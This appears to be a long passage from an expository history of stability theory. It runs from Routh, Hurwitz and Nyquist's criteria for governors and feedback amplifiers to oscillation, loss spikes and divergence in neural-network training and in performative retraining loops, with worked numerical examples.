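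Routh's array for the same cubic has exactly these numbers in its first column. They match because subtracting a multiple of one row from a later row does not change the determinant of any corner block. Such subtractions can turn everything below the table's diagonal into zeros, which leaves Routh's numbers on the diagonal. In 1911, 16 years after Hurwitz's paper and 34 years after Routh's essay, the Italian mathematician Enrico Bompiani proved that the two tests are identical.

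The array is usually quicker for numerical work. For a seventh-degree equation, it takes nine cross-multiplications, and the remaining entries are copies of the constant term. A determinant with seven rows, written out in full, is a sum of 5,040 products, although many contain a zero. The determinants are more convenient for general formulas because each one is already an expression in the coefficients.

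Routh's result was slow to reach mathematicians in continental Europe. According to Fuller, it became known mainly through Routh's textbook on the dynamics of rigid bodies. Felix Klein, who had supervised Hurwitz's doctorate, came across the book in about 1897 and arranged a German translation. By then Hurwitz had published his own test.

### Hermite's earlier solution

Neither Routh nor Hurwitz knew that the French mathematician Charles Hermite had already solved the problem. Åström dates Hermite's paper to 1854, 14 years before *On Governors*. Hermite wanted to know how many roots of an equation lie within given limits, not whether machines are stable, and he counted the roots with positive imaginary parts. Multiplying every root by i or −i turns the complex plane through a right angle and puts the stability problem in this form.

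Hermite's method builds a quadratic expression from the coefficients. In the form that applies to stability, the expression for the cubic n³ + a₁n² + a₂n + a₃ is

a₁u² + 2a₃uw + a₂a₃w² + (a₁a₂ − a₃)v².

All the roots have negative real parts if and only if this expression is positive whenever u, v and w are not all zero. Setting u and w to zero shows that a₁a₂ must be greater than a₃. The condition Maxwell stated in 1868 was therefore already implicit in pure mathematics, but an engineer would have had to recognise that a theorem about counting roots applied to governors.

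### What the engineer has to know

A nineteenth-century engineer could easily do the arithmetic for either test. Obtaining reliable coefficients was harder. The engineer needed an equation of motion for every part that mattered, linearised about steady running, and a value for each moment of inertia, each viscosity and the strength of each connection. A drawing gave the masses and lengths, but the friction usually had to come from an experiment, such as timing how quickly the balls stopped swinging when disconnected from the valve. If the equations left out an important lag, the test's result might not hold for the real machine, which is why Stodola's checks at the plant mattered as much as Hurwitz's proof.

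If a system has a pure delay, such as the τ seconds a pressure change takes to travel along a pipe, its characteristic equation contains a term with e^(−τn) and is no longer a polynomial. The engineer must then approximate that term before using the array or the determinants.

Small errors in the coefficients can also matter more as the degree rises. Åström gives the extreme case of x²⁰ = 0, whose roots are all zero. Changing the right-hand side to one ten-billionth moves them about 0.32 away from zero. He recommends the algebraic tests for low-order systems and warns against relying on polynomial coefficients for high-order ones. If the engineer knows each coefficient only within certain limits, a theorem that Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 reduces the infinitely many possible equations to four that need testing. If those four pass, all the others do too. This test can reject a real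 machine that is stable, because one uncertain constant often appears in several coefficients, which then cannot all take their worst values at once.

Neither test directly measures how far a machine is from instability. The numbers in Routh's column shrink towards zero near the limit, but their size depends on the units. For Jenkin's governor with M, B, F and Y equal to 1 and G equal to 1.9, just below the limit of 2, the n¹ entry is 0.05 when time is in seconds and 180 when it is in minutes.

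Shifting the equation gives a partial measure. If the engineer writes n = m − σ and applies the test to the equation for m, a pass means that every part of the disturbance dies away faster than e^(−σt). With G equal to 0.5, Jenkin's governor has the equation n³ + 2n² + n + 0.5 = 0. For σ = 0.2 this becomes

m³ + 1.4m² + 0.32m + 0.372 = 0,

which passes because 1.4 × 0.32 is greater than 0.372. For σ = 0.25 the shifted equation fails, so the slowest part of the disturbance decays at a rate between 0.2 and 0.25 a second.

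A satisfactory decay rate does not show how much extra delay or gain the machine could tolerate. To find out, the engineer has to put each possible change into the equations and repeat the test. Bissell points out that later tests based on measurements show directly how close a loop is to instability.

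## How far the theory reached, 1868 to 1948

Governors had spread widely without any theory of stability, and for decades after 1868 most of the people who built and ran them still worked without one. This conflicts with a common story that hunting plagued British industry until engineers learned from Maxwell's paper how to cure it.

### Who knew the stability conditions

Åström quotes Bennett's finding that for many years only the scientific circle of Maxwell, Thomson, Airy and Siemens knew the stability conditions. Ordinary engineers were unaware of them.

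Cambridge was a partial exception. University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain and the Cambridge Contribution* suggests that from Maxwell's time onwards, students there learned to analyse governor stability, first in mathematics and later in the engineering course that began in 1894. An engineering examination included the subject in 1897. Some British engineers could therefore test a governor for stability by the end of the century, but one university could train only a small part of the trade.

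The theory spread further on the Continent, where Vyshnegradskii and Stodola had written for engineers about the machines they used. Åström and Kumar (2014) report in *Control* that designers of turbine controls widely used Vyshnegradskii's work. In 1905 Max Tolle gathered the results in a German textbook on the control of engines and turbines, which went through three editions by 1922. Bissell notes that the later editions included Hurwitz's test. Even so, he writes that few engineers at the end of the nineteenth century analysed how a governed machine moves after a disturbance. Engineers' graphical methods dealt mainly with steady running.

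### What a governor handbook advised

The American engineer W. Trinks taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and helped plant operators whose engines would not run steadily. In *Governors and the Governing of Prime Movers* (1919), he described the British and French research as "of no benefit to the practical engineer" because it had appeared in the proceedings of astronomical and philosophical societies. His historical introduction does not mention Maxwell, and his bibliography, meant to list the most important and accessible works on governors, leaves out Airy, Maxwell and Hurwitz.

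According to Trinks, operating engineers learned about hunting from experience. Inventors sold governors designed to hold exactly the same speed at every load, and engines fitted with them hunted perpetually. The engineers found that they needed oil dampers, and they often hid stabilising springs inside the governors. The dampers provided viscous resistance, which was Maxwell's remedy, but the engineers did not know why it worked. Trinks had a reason to stress their ignorance, since his book was meant to end it, but his account agrees with Bennett's.

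Trinks considered Vyshnegradskii's papers the foundation of the modern theory, yet he reported that engineers had scoffed at them. The mathematics put the engineers off, and so did the conclusion that an engine could not run stably without an oil damper, since many engines ran stably without one.

He suggested that friction between the weights and their guides provided the damping. When a governor's weights move outwards at speed v on a spindle turning at ω, each weight of mass m presses sideways on its guide with a force of 2mωv. If the coefficient of friction is f, the guide resists the movement with a force of 2fmωv. This resistance is proportional to v, so it damps the weights as oil would. For a 5-kilogram weight at 36 revolutions a minute, with f equal to 0.1, it is about 3.8 newtons for each metre per second. The engine used earlier to illustrate Vyshnegradskii's condition needed only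 about 1 newton for each metre per second to be stable. Many governors may therefore have had the damping that the theory required without anyone noticing.

The handbook's practical advice combined theory with workshop experience. If an engine began to hunt after months or years of good service, Trinks told the operator to look for leaking oil, a slipping belt, worn parts or friction. To check for friction, the operator moved the governor gently up and down by hand. If the hunting stopped, friction was the cause.

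An English-language manual in print by 1919 lists four remedies for a new engine that hunts at every load: more damping, a heavier flywheel, a governor that moves more promptly, or a larger difference between the speeds at full load and no load. These correspond to the four quantities in Vyshnegradskii's condition, so the theory had reached at least one such manual by then, though by way of Russia and Germany.

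Trinks left out Stodola's seventh-order analysis as beyond the limits of his book. For governors that used a separate source of power to move the valve, he gave a much simpler formula. Suppose the machine suddenly loses a fraction Z of its full load. Let Tᵣ be the time the mechanism takes to close the valve completely, and Tₛ the time full torque would take to bring the machine from rest to normal speed. The surplus torque falls steadily to zero over a time ZTᵣ, so the speed rises by a fraction

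Z²Tᵣ/(2Tₛ).

With Tᵣ at 2 seconds and Tₛ at 10 seconds, losing half the load raises the speed by 2.5%. An engineer could do this calculation without solving a differential equation, but it gives only the first rise in speed and does not show whether later swings die away.

Even well-informed engineers disagreed about the cause of hunting. Trinks quoted the 1905 edition of Routh's textbook on dynamics, which stated that a governor's defect was that it "acts too quickly". Trinks objected that most progress had come from making governors act more quickly. Routh and Trinks may have meant different things by acting quickly. Moving the valve further for a given change of speed raises the gain and can cause hunting, whereas making the balls lighter shortens their delay and helps to prevent it.

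Other industries also relied more on trial than on theory. Åström and Kumar recount how someone at the Taylor Instrument Company accidentally left a restriction in an air line of a temperature controller, which made the controller respond to how fast the temperature was changing. It worked perfectly on machines for making rayon. Engineers in different fields invented and patented both this kind of correction and integral action many times. Aircraft designers had good linear equations of flight by 1911, but these did not affect autopilot design until the mid-1950s, partly because the calculations took too long.

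### Black's amplifier

The next major advance in stability theory came from the telephone industry. A long line needed amplifiers at intervals to restore the fading signal, and each one added errors. Changes in battery voltage altered its gain. Its vacuum tubes distorted the signal slightly, which made calls sharing the same wire interfere with one another.

In August 1927, on a ferry across the Hudson River, the Bell Laboratories engineer Harold Black thought of a way to reduce both faults. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes building an amplifier with far more gain than necessary and feeding part of its output back to the input to "throw away the excess gain".

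Let μ be the gain of the amplifier alone and β the fraction of the output that returns to the input. For an input e, the output E satisfies E = μ(e + βE), so

E = μe/(1 − μβ).

Suppose μ is 10,000 and β is −0.01, where the minus sign means the returning signal opposes the input. The overall gain is then 10,000/101, or about 99.0. If ageing tubes reduce μ by 10%, the overall gain falls only to 98.9. When μβ is large, the gain is close to −1/β, which depends on a few simple, steady components instead of the tubes. The feedback also divides the distortion by about 100.

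Black measured how much feedback stabilized an amplifier's gain. When the supply voltage went from 240 to 260 volts, the gain of a conventional amplifier changed by about 0.7 decibels, and that of a feedback amplifier by less than 0.01. (An increase of 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten.) In a trial at Morristown, New Jersey, engineers connected 70 feedback amplifiers one after another. If 70 conventional amplifiers all drifted by 0.7 decibels in the same direction, the power at the end of the line would change by a factor of about 80,000. If each drifted by 0.01 decibels, the power would change by about 17%.

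The patent took nine years, partly because the examiners did not believe that an amplifier with so much feedback could work. Their doubts had some basis, because feedback amplifiers often produced a loud, steady tone, which engineers called singing.

Singing in an amplifier has the same cause as hunting in a governor. Each stage of an amplifier delays the signal slightly, and the same delay takes up more of a cycle at a higher frequency. At some frequency the delays add up to half a cycle, so the feedback that should oppose the input reinforces it. If the signal also returns at least as strong as it started, it can sustain itself. Black noted that this usually happened at frequencies outside the range the amplifier was meant to carry, so the designer had to control the delays far above and below that range.

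He first assumed that an amplifier would sing whenever μβ was a real number of at least 1 at some frequency. His experiments suggested that the rule was more complicated, and he took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist.

### Nyquist's criterion

Existing calculations of whether a feedback amplifier would be stable gave contradictory answers. If one trip round the loop multiplies a signal by R, successive trips add up to 1 + R + R² and so on, which has a finite total only if the size of R is below 1. By this reasoning, any loop that strengthened the signal would be unstable, but engineers had stable amplifiers with R at about −100. The usual formula for the total, 1/(1 − R), gives a sensible value for R = −100, but it also gives a finite value for R = 2, where a real amplifier oscillates. Nyquist explained in *Regeneration Theory* (1932) that these methods ignored how a signal builds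 up after it first enters the loop.

His own method starts with the loop open. An engineer feeds in a steady sine wave, waits for the response to settle, and records the size and timing of the returning wave. Each frequency gives one point in the complex plane. The point's distance from zero is the ratio of the returning wave's size to the original's, and its angle shows how far the returning wave has shifted within its cycle. The points for all frequencies form a curve, which the engineer completes with its mirror image across the horizontal axis.

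Nyquist's rule depends on whether this closed curve surrounds one critical point. In his version the point is 1, which represents a signal that returns unchanged. Later engineers left the reversal of the signal out of the measurement, which moves the critical point to −1, and the rest of this section uses −1. A loop that is stable while open will be stable when closed if −1 lies outside the curve, and unstable if −1 lies inside or on it.

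The proof is closely related to Routh's. If L(s) is the open-loop response, with s in place of the earlier λ or n, the characteristic equation of the closed loop is 1 + L(s) = 0. A line from −1 to a point on the curve represents 1 + L, and the number of complete turns the line makes as that point traces the whole curve equals the number of roots with positive real parts.

Unlike Routh's array, Nyquist's test can use measurements of the whole loop instead of equations for its parts. Black published measured curves for two amplifiers, one stable and one unstable. *Regeneration Theory and Experiment*, a Bell Laboratories paper of 1934, emphasised that the criterion applied to any arrangement of amplifier and circuit. But the measurements require a machine that already exists and can run safely with its loop open.

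The curve also explained why Black's first rule had failed. Nyquist drew examples in which the signal returned larger than before and exactly in step at two frequencies, yet the curve did not enclose the critical point. Reducing the gain of such an amplifier can make it start to sing, because as the gain rises from a low value the amplifier is first stable, then sings, then becomes stable again, and may later sing once more.

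### Three equal lags

A loop with three identical stages shows how the tests of Routh and Nyquist compare. Suppose each stage responds to a sudden change with a time constant of one second, and the total gain for slow signals is K. The open loop's response is

L(s) = K/(1 + s)³.

For Routh's test, setting 1 + L(s) to zero gives (1 + s)³ + K = 0, or

s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + K = 0.

The first column of the array is 1, 3, (8 − K)/3 and 1 + K. The loop is therefore stable for positive K below 8. At K = 8 the third row is zero, and the row above it gives 3s² + 9 = 0. The roots are s = ±1.73i, so the loop oscillates once every 3.6 seconds.

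Nyquist's test uses a sine wave input of frequency ω, in radians per second. Each stage divides the wave's amplitude by √(1 + ω²) and delays the wave by an angle whose tangent is ω. The curve crosses the negative real axis when each of the three stages delays the wave by 60 degrees, for a total of 180. At that point ω = √3, or about 1.73, so each stage halves the amplitude and the three together divide it by 8. The crossing is therefore at −K/8, which reaches −1 when K = 8. Routh's method gave the same limit and frequency.

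Nyquist's curve also shows how close a stable loop is to hunting. The gain margin, here 8/K, is the factor by which the gain could rise before the curve reached −1. The phase margin is the extra delay, expressed as an angle, that would bring the loop to the point of hunting, measured at the frequency where the signal returns at its original size. For K = 4 this frequency is 1.23 radians per second, where the three stages delay the signal by 153 degrees, leaving a phase margin of 27 degrees. At that frequency, 27 degrees takes 0.38 seconds, so a pure delay of that length anywhere in the loop would start it hunting.

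| K | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra delay that causes hunting | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 68° | 1.54 seconds | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 27° | 0.38 seconds | 20% |
| 6 | 1.33 | 10° | 0.12 seconds | 14% |
| 8 | 1 | 0° | none needed | does not settle |

The last column gives the fraction of a steady disturbance that the loop leaves uncorrected, 1/(1 + K). As with Watt's governor, a higher gain reduces the lasting error but brings the loop closer to hunting.

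Stability depends on the number of lags as much as on the gain. Nyquist worked through loops with one, two and four equal lags. With one or two, the total phase lag never quite reaches 180 degrees, so no gain makes the loop unstable, although the phase margin of the two-lag loop shrinks towards zero as the gain rises. With four, the loop becomes unstable once the gain K exceeds 4.

Black's amplifiers needed loop gains of 100 or more, which is possible if the lags are unequal. If two of the three stages in the example respond a hundred times faster than the third, Routh's condition allows K to reach about 204. As frequency rises, the slow stage weakens the signal greatly before the fast ones add much delay.

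Hendrik Bode, another Bell Laboratories engineer, introduced the two margins and developed methods for shaping the curve. He also proved that if feedback suppresses disturbances at some frequencies, it must amplify them at others. In the example with K = 4, feedback reduces a steady disturbance to a fifth of its original size but doubles one that repeats every 3.6 seconds.

### How control became a discipline

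Engineers outside the telephone industry were slow to see that Nyquist's work applied to their machines. In 1934 Harold Hazen of MIT published a theory of servomechanisms, powered systems that make a load follow a commanded position. According to Bissell, Hazen seems to have known of Nyquist's results, but like almost everyone else he did not recognise how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier. In 1937 the German engineer Winfried Oppelt published a paper comparing the control of aircraft with that of pressure and temperature. Åström, in *Automatic Control Emerges*, quotes Oppelt's recollection that the paper remained unknown outside aeronautics.

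The Second World War brought these groups together. Aiming an anti-aircraft gun meant tracking a fast aircraft, predicting where it would be and swinging a heavy gun to point there. Under manual control this could take up to 14 people. Governments put mechanical, electrical and telephone engineers to work on the problem alongside mathematicians. One laboratory at MIT designed a control system for guns, and American factories made 40,000 of them.

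In 1942, Arnold Tustin in Britain described a method for designing gun controls from measured responses. According to the University of Cambridge, a mathematician later pointed out its connection with Nyquist's criterion. After the war, engineers published the methods in textbooks, and universities began to teach the control of guns, aircraft, engines and chemical plants as one subject.

In *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) named the new field of control and communication in animals and machines after the Greek word for a steersman, from which "governor" also descends. Wiener, who had worked on predicting aircraft paths, chose the name partly to recognize Maxwell's paper, which he considered the first significant one on feedback.

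Many later writers trace control theory to Maxwell. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (2017) describes his paper as the first systematic study of feedback control, and the University of Cambridge's history dates the birth of control theory to it. These judgements show Maxwell's reputation today, but they are not evidence that earlier engineers used his work.

There is a good case for dating the birth of control theory to 1868. Maxwell's paper that year turned stability into a general question about the roots of an equation, which Airy's earlier work had not done. Routh answered that question for equations of every degree within ten years, and Nyquist found a more practical way to answer it in 1932.

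The case for dating the discipline of control to the 1930s and 1940s is that a discipline needs more than a correct theory. Before then, people who controlled engines, ships, aircraft and telephone lines had few shared methods and often did not know that their problems were related. Åström and Kumar date control's emergence as a separate field to the middle of the twentieth century for this reason.

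The stability theory of governors begins with Maxwell, but control theory, which now honours him, did not grow directly from his paper. Nyquist's article does not cite Maxwell, Routh or Hurwitz. Its only reference for mechanics is a textbook by Peter Tait and William Thomson, whose governor Maxwell had analysed in 1868.

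## Oscillation and divergence while a neural network is trained

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label, using a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a computer runs the network on a set of examples and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly and repeats the process. This procedure is called gradient descent. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes training as a closed loop in the sense of control theory.

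### Step size and curvature

The simplest loss is bowl-shaped. Let x be the distance of one weight from its best value and let the loss be ½cx², where c is the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides rise. The slope at x is cx. Gradient descent moves the weight downhill by the slope times a step size s, also called the learning rate, so the new error is (1 − sc)x. This is the once-a-second correction rule with a gain of k = sc, and the weight settles only if c is below 2/s. With s = 0.1 the limit is 20, and at c = 21 each step overshoots the best value and makes the error 10% larger.

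A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and near any point the steepest direction limits the step size. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, a step size of 0.09 works in both directions, but 0.11 fails in the steep one. Even at 0.09, each step removes only 9% of the error in the shallow direction, so an engineer wants the largest step size that the steepest direction allows. Researchers call the curvature in that direction the sharpness.

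### What happens at the limit

In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights change. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness throughout training. They computed each step from all the training examples, which removes the randomness of ordinary training. Their main illustration was a small network that classified 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

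The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/s. With a step size of 0.01, it reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the linear theory predicts. About 215 steps later, the swing was large enough to make the loss jump. The swing then stopped growing, which the theory does not explain. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises.

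Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven types of network trained on CIFAR-10 images, and in others trained on different tasks, including a small language model. They also cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The sharpness immediately started rising again and levelled off near the new limit of 300, so the step size had been holding it down.

Staying below the limit throughout would have been very slow. In a larger image-classification network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to avoid oscillation. To remain stable throughout, the step size would have had to be below about 0.0009, and training would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

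The linear theory therefore predicted the threshold, the direction of the swing and its early growth, but it was wrong about the outcome. The usual advice drawn from it was also poor. Resetting the step size to 1/sharpness at every step made the loss fall each time, but training was slower than with a fixed step size that often made the loss rise.

### Why the swing stops growing

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, traced the missing effect to the first term that a linear analysis leaves out. A loss with only two weights, x and c, shows how it works:

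½cx² − 0.5c.

This is a valley. Its floor, at x = 0, slopes downwards as c increases, but c is also the curvature of its walls, so the valley gets narrower on the way down. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

x becomes (1 − 0.1c)x, and c becomes c + 0.05(1 − x²).

When x is small, c rises by about 0.05 per step. Once c passes 20, x swings from one wall to the other, and the swings grow. When the swing is wider than 1, the last bracket becomes negative and c starts to fall. The table shows a run that starts with c = 20 and x = 0.1.

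| Step | Curvature c | Size of x | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.10 | curvature reaches the limit |
| 20 | 21.0 | 0.25 | swing growing |
| 33 | 21.4 | 1.12 | curvature at its highest |
| 43 | 19.7 | 2.89 | swing at its widest |
| 51 | 18.1 | 0.99 | curvature at its lowest |
| 60 | 18.4 | 0.17 | swing dying away, curvature rising |

The curvature returns to 20 at about step 91, and the cycle starts again. In a real network, the loss can keep falling during these cycles because the weights also move in many other directions.

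This is a second feedback loop inside the first, and it has integral action because the curvature keeps falling as long as the swing is too wide. The two effects balance when c is 20 and the swing's size is 1. For small departures from this balance, treating the steps as continuous gives the characteristic equation λ² + 1 = 0, the same as for the undamped Siemens governor described earlier. The cycle therefore has no damping of its own. Damian and colleagues show that such equations are a form of the predator-prey model from ecology, in which two populations rise and fall in turn.

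Their real networks did settle, after a few cycles, into swings of nearly constant size. A likely reason is that each swing's effect on the curvature fades over later steps, which would act like viscous damping. Their fuller equations allow for this fading. The team tested those equations on two image classifiers and a small network that classified film reviews by tone, and the predictions closely followed the measured loss and sharpness.

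The analysis covers only one unstable direction. In practice, several directions reach the limit one after another, and the motion becomes much more irregular. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, dealt with this by predicting only the average path of the weights. They assumed that the swings are always just large enough to stop the curvature from passing 2/s. In the two-weight example, this means that x² averages 1. The assumption determines the average size of the swings, even with several unstable directions, and that size determines how far the swings push the weights off the path that very small steps would take.

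To test the method, they ran gradient descent and computed the predicted average path from the same starting weights, using six types of network and two loss functions. The actual and predicted paths generally stayed close, while the path for very small steps drifted away from them once the sharpness reached the limit. The loss along the average path never rises, which explains how training can make steady progress while the measured loss rises and falls.

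The derivation is not a rigorous proof, and the predictions get worse as the step size grows. They are also less reliable for networks whose formulas have corners, as those of many practical networks do. Neither theory explains why the sharpness tends to rise.

Practical training also differs from these experiments because each step normally uses a small random batch of examples. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness then does not always settle at a fixed value, and that nobody could calculate its level from the step size alone. Larger steps and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness.

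Even without this randomness, a sharpness above the limit is not a reliable sign of trouble. In a small language model trained at the limit, Farid measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/s, although the curvature along the step taken was 2/s. A network at the edge of stability is often training well, unlike a governor that has crossed its stability limit, which needs repair.

### Two networks trained against each other

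The closest parallel to a hunting governor is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a leading method for producing artificial images in 2018. In a GAN, a generator network makes images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. As each network improves, the other's task changes, so training no longer minimizes a single fixed loss function.

A game with two numbers shows the problem. One player changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. The balance point is x = 0, y = 0. With very small steps the rules are

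dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x,

which again give λ² + 1 = 0. The players circle the balance point at a constant distance. With steps of size h, taken by both players at once, x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx, and the distance from balance is multiplied by √(1 + h²). For h = 0.1 the factor is about 1.005, so after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from balance as when they started. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not stop it. If the players take turns instead, and h is below 2, the swings neither grow steadily nor die away.

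Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, used a slightly more general form of this game as the simplest possible GAN. The generator produces a single number x, the real data are all zero, and the discriminator is a straight line of slope y. When x is far from zero, the slope steepens and pushes x back toward zero. The slope is steepest when x reaches zero, so x overshoots, just as a governor's balls pass the right height at their greatest speed.

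Their remedy was a penalty on the discriminator's slope. In the game, this subtracts γy²/2 from the second player's score, where γ is the strength of the penalty. The equation for y becomes dy/dt = x − γy, and the characteristic equation becomes

λ² + γλ + 1 = 0.

The middle term is viscous damping. With γ = 1 and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the oscillation shrinks by nearly 5% a step. At γ = 2 it disappears. Raising γ further slows the return to equilibrium, as a liquid that is too thick does in Jenkin's governor. At γ = 10, the slowest part of the disturbance decays at a rate of only about 0.1.

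Mescheder and colleagues then proved that, under certain assumptions, a penalty of this kind makes a full-sized GAN settle if it starts close enough to balance and takes small enough steps. The result holds whether the penalty applies to the discriminator's response to real images or to generated ones. When they trained GANs on large collections of photographs, those without a penalty soon produced only a narrow range of images, while those with a penalty on real images alone trained stably.

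The condition that training starts close to balance turned out to matter. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained small GANs on a test set with 1,000 kinds of image. With the penalty on real images alone, training diverged early, both with the usual loss and with a newer one that also meets the local stability condition. With the newer loss, they tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 100, and none worked.

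Their explanation is that generated images look nothing like real ones at the start of training, so a penalty on real images does little to control how the discriminator responds to generated ones. Applying both penalties made training stable. GANs trained this way produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image with the usual loss and all 1,000 with the newer loss. The GANs with only the penalty on real images had passed a stability test that applied only near balance, much like a Watt governor that settles after a small disturbance but hunts after a large change of load.

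Control theory can sometimes give a stronger guarantee. *Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (2023) describes a random control signal that makes the simplest GAN settle from any starting point. The proof covers only a model with two adjustable numbers, not a full-sized network.

### Loss spikes in large training runs

Developers of large language models often see the loss jump during training. It may soon recover, or it may stay high and ruin the model. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, defines a spike as a loss far outside its recent range. Most of the model's spikes came in the first 40% of training. The team returned to an earlier saved copy of the weights only when a spike was unusually wide.

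A later report from the same project, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes a family of models, the largest with 375 billion weights. In the 32-billion-weight model, only 52% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training. The size of the gradient, the slope that each correction follows, was of little use in predicting them. The team again relied on restarts and rollbacks, which repair the damage but don't remove its cause.

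Lowering the learning rate is the most obvious remedy, but it has the same drawback as a delicate governor linkage. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes in a large model trained on molecules. The model's developers investigated the spikes by varying one setting after another. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and raised the final loss. Networks with fewer than ten layers had no spikes.

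In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used linear stability theory to look for a cause of loss spikes within Adam, the usual method for training language models. Adam gives each weight its own step size by dividing the learning rate by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. As training succeeds, the gradients shrink and the step sizes grow. On a bowl-shaped loss function with a curvature of 1, the loss shot up once the step size reached about 38. Linear theory puts the limit at exactly 38. The limit would be 2 if Adam didn't also average the direction of its recent steps.

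Adam can keep taking steps that are too long while an oscillation grows, because it measures gradient size with a delay. It keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a setting called β₂ determines how slowly that average changes. At the common value of 0.999, a gradient ten times the recent average size shortens the next step by only about 5%. At 0.95, the same gradient shortens the step by nearly 60%.

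Bai and colleagues found that brief excursions above the limit caused only small oscillations, while longer ones caused spikes. They also found that curvature along the gradient was a better warning sign than the sharpness. Lowering β₂ reduced the spikes, so in this case stability theory was useful for both explaining the instability and correcting it.

That remedy does not prevent every failure. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models trained with β₂ at 0.95 still failed late in training. In one comparison, two models with 404 million weights were trained on 96 billion pieces of text and had almost the same loss for most of the run. The one with the higher learning rate then got steadily worse and never recovered.

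The cause was rounding. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a shared upward drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. Adam causes such a drift because it scales the corrections for common and rare words differently. But in the 16-bit number format that many developers use to save time and memory, the gaps between numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 256 and 512 the format can represent only even whole numbers, so when the scores drift that high, small differences between them disappear.

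Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the precision of the final layer, which produces the scores. Models with less precise arithmetic failed sooner, and those with 32-bit arithmetic remained stable throughout the experiment. A stability calculation that assumed exact arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, much as Vyshnegradskii's linear equations left out the effects of dry friction.

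The same experiments help to distinguish remedies derived from theory from those found by trial. Developers had long handled spikes by returning to a saved copy of the model and skipping the data that seemed to cause them. When the team tried this on short, sudden spikes, it only postponed the next one. Google's PaLM developers had found a better remedy, a small penalty on large scores, after seeing the scores grow out of control.

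Chen and colleagues derived another remedy from the mathematics of the drift. They replaced Adam in the final layer with a simpler method that does not rescale each correction separately, which prevented the late failures. They found that both their method and the earlier penalty kept the rounding error small. The penalty had worked for years before anyone gave this explanation, much like the oil dampers engineers fitted to governors by trial.

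### Collapse during reinforcement learning

After learning from text, many language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Performance can improve for a long time and then collapse. One suspected cause is that developers generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and calculate the weight adjustments with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer even when the weights are identical. Each adjustment therefore relies on a slightly inaccurate measurement of the model's behaviour.

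*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that this mismatch changes as training proceeds and that smaller updates keep it down, whereas many researchers had treated it as a fixed numerical flaw. If larger updates widen the mismatch and the mismatch makes the updates worse, the two form a feedback loop that can grow out of control. The paper proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a set minimum, which kept training stable in the experiments. The researchers chose the interval from their observations rather than calculating it from a stability condition.

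Other groups have tried to reduce the mismatch directly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) cites work that switches to a 16-bit format with smaller gaps between numbers. That paper and *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both cite a method for models that use only some of their parts to process each piece of text. The method makes the two programs choose the same parts. These remedies make the loop's measurement more accurate, whereas a lower learning rate reduces the loop's gain.

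## Models retrained on data they have influenced

A neural network can oscillate within a single training run, but a slower feedback loop starts when people use the finished model. The model affects what they do or publish, and its developer trains the next version on the resulting data. Each cycle may take hours or years. Training on users' approval creates a similar loop.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

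A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls such predictions performative. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest road after a concert, which causes drivers to crowd onto that road until it is no longer the fastest.

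The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining converges. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its own use. Retraining it on those data returns the same model, so it is a steady state of the loop.

Their theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the population reacts to the model. If the weights of two models differ by a distance d, the data that result from using them differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is the average distance the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. The other two constants describe the loss function. The strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on its curvature in every direction. The joint smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much its slope changes when the weights or a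 data point move by one unit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

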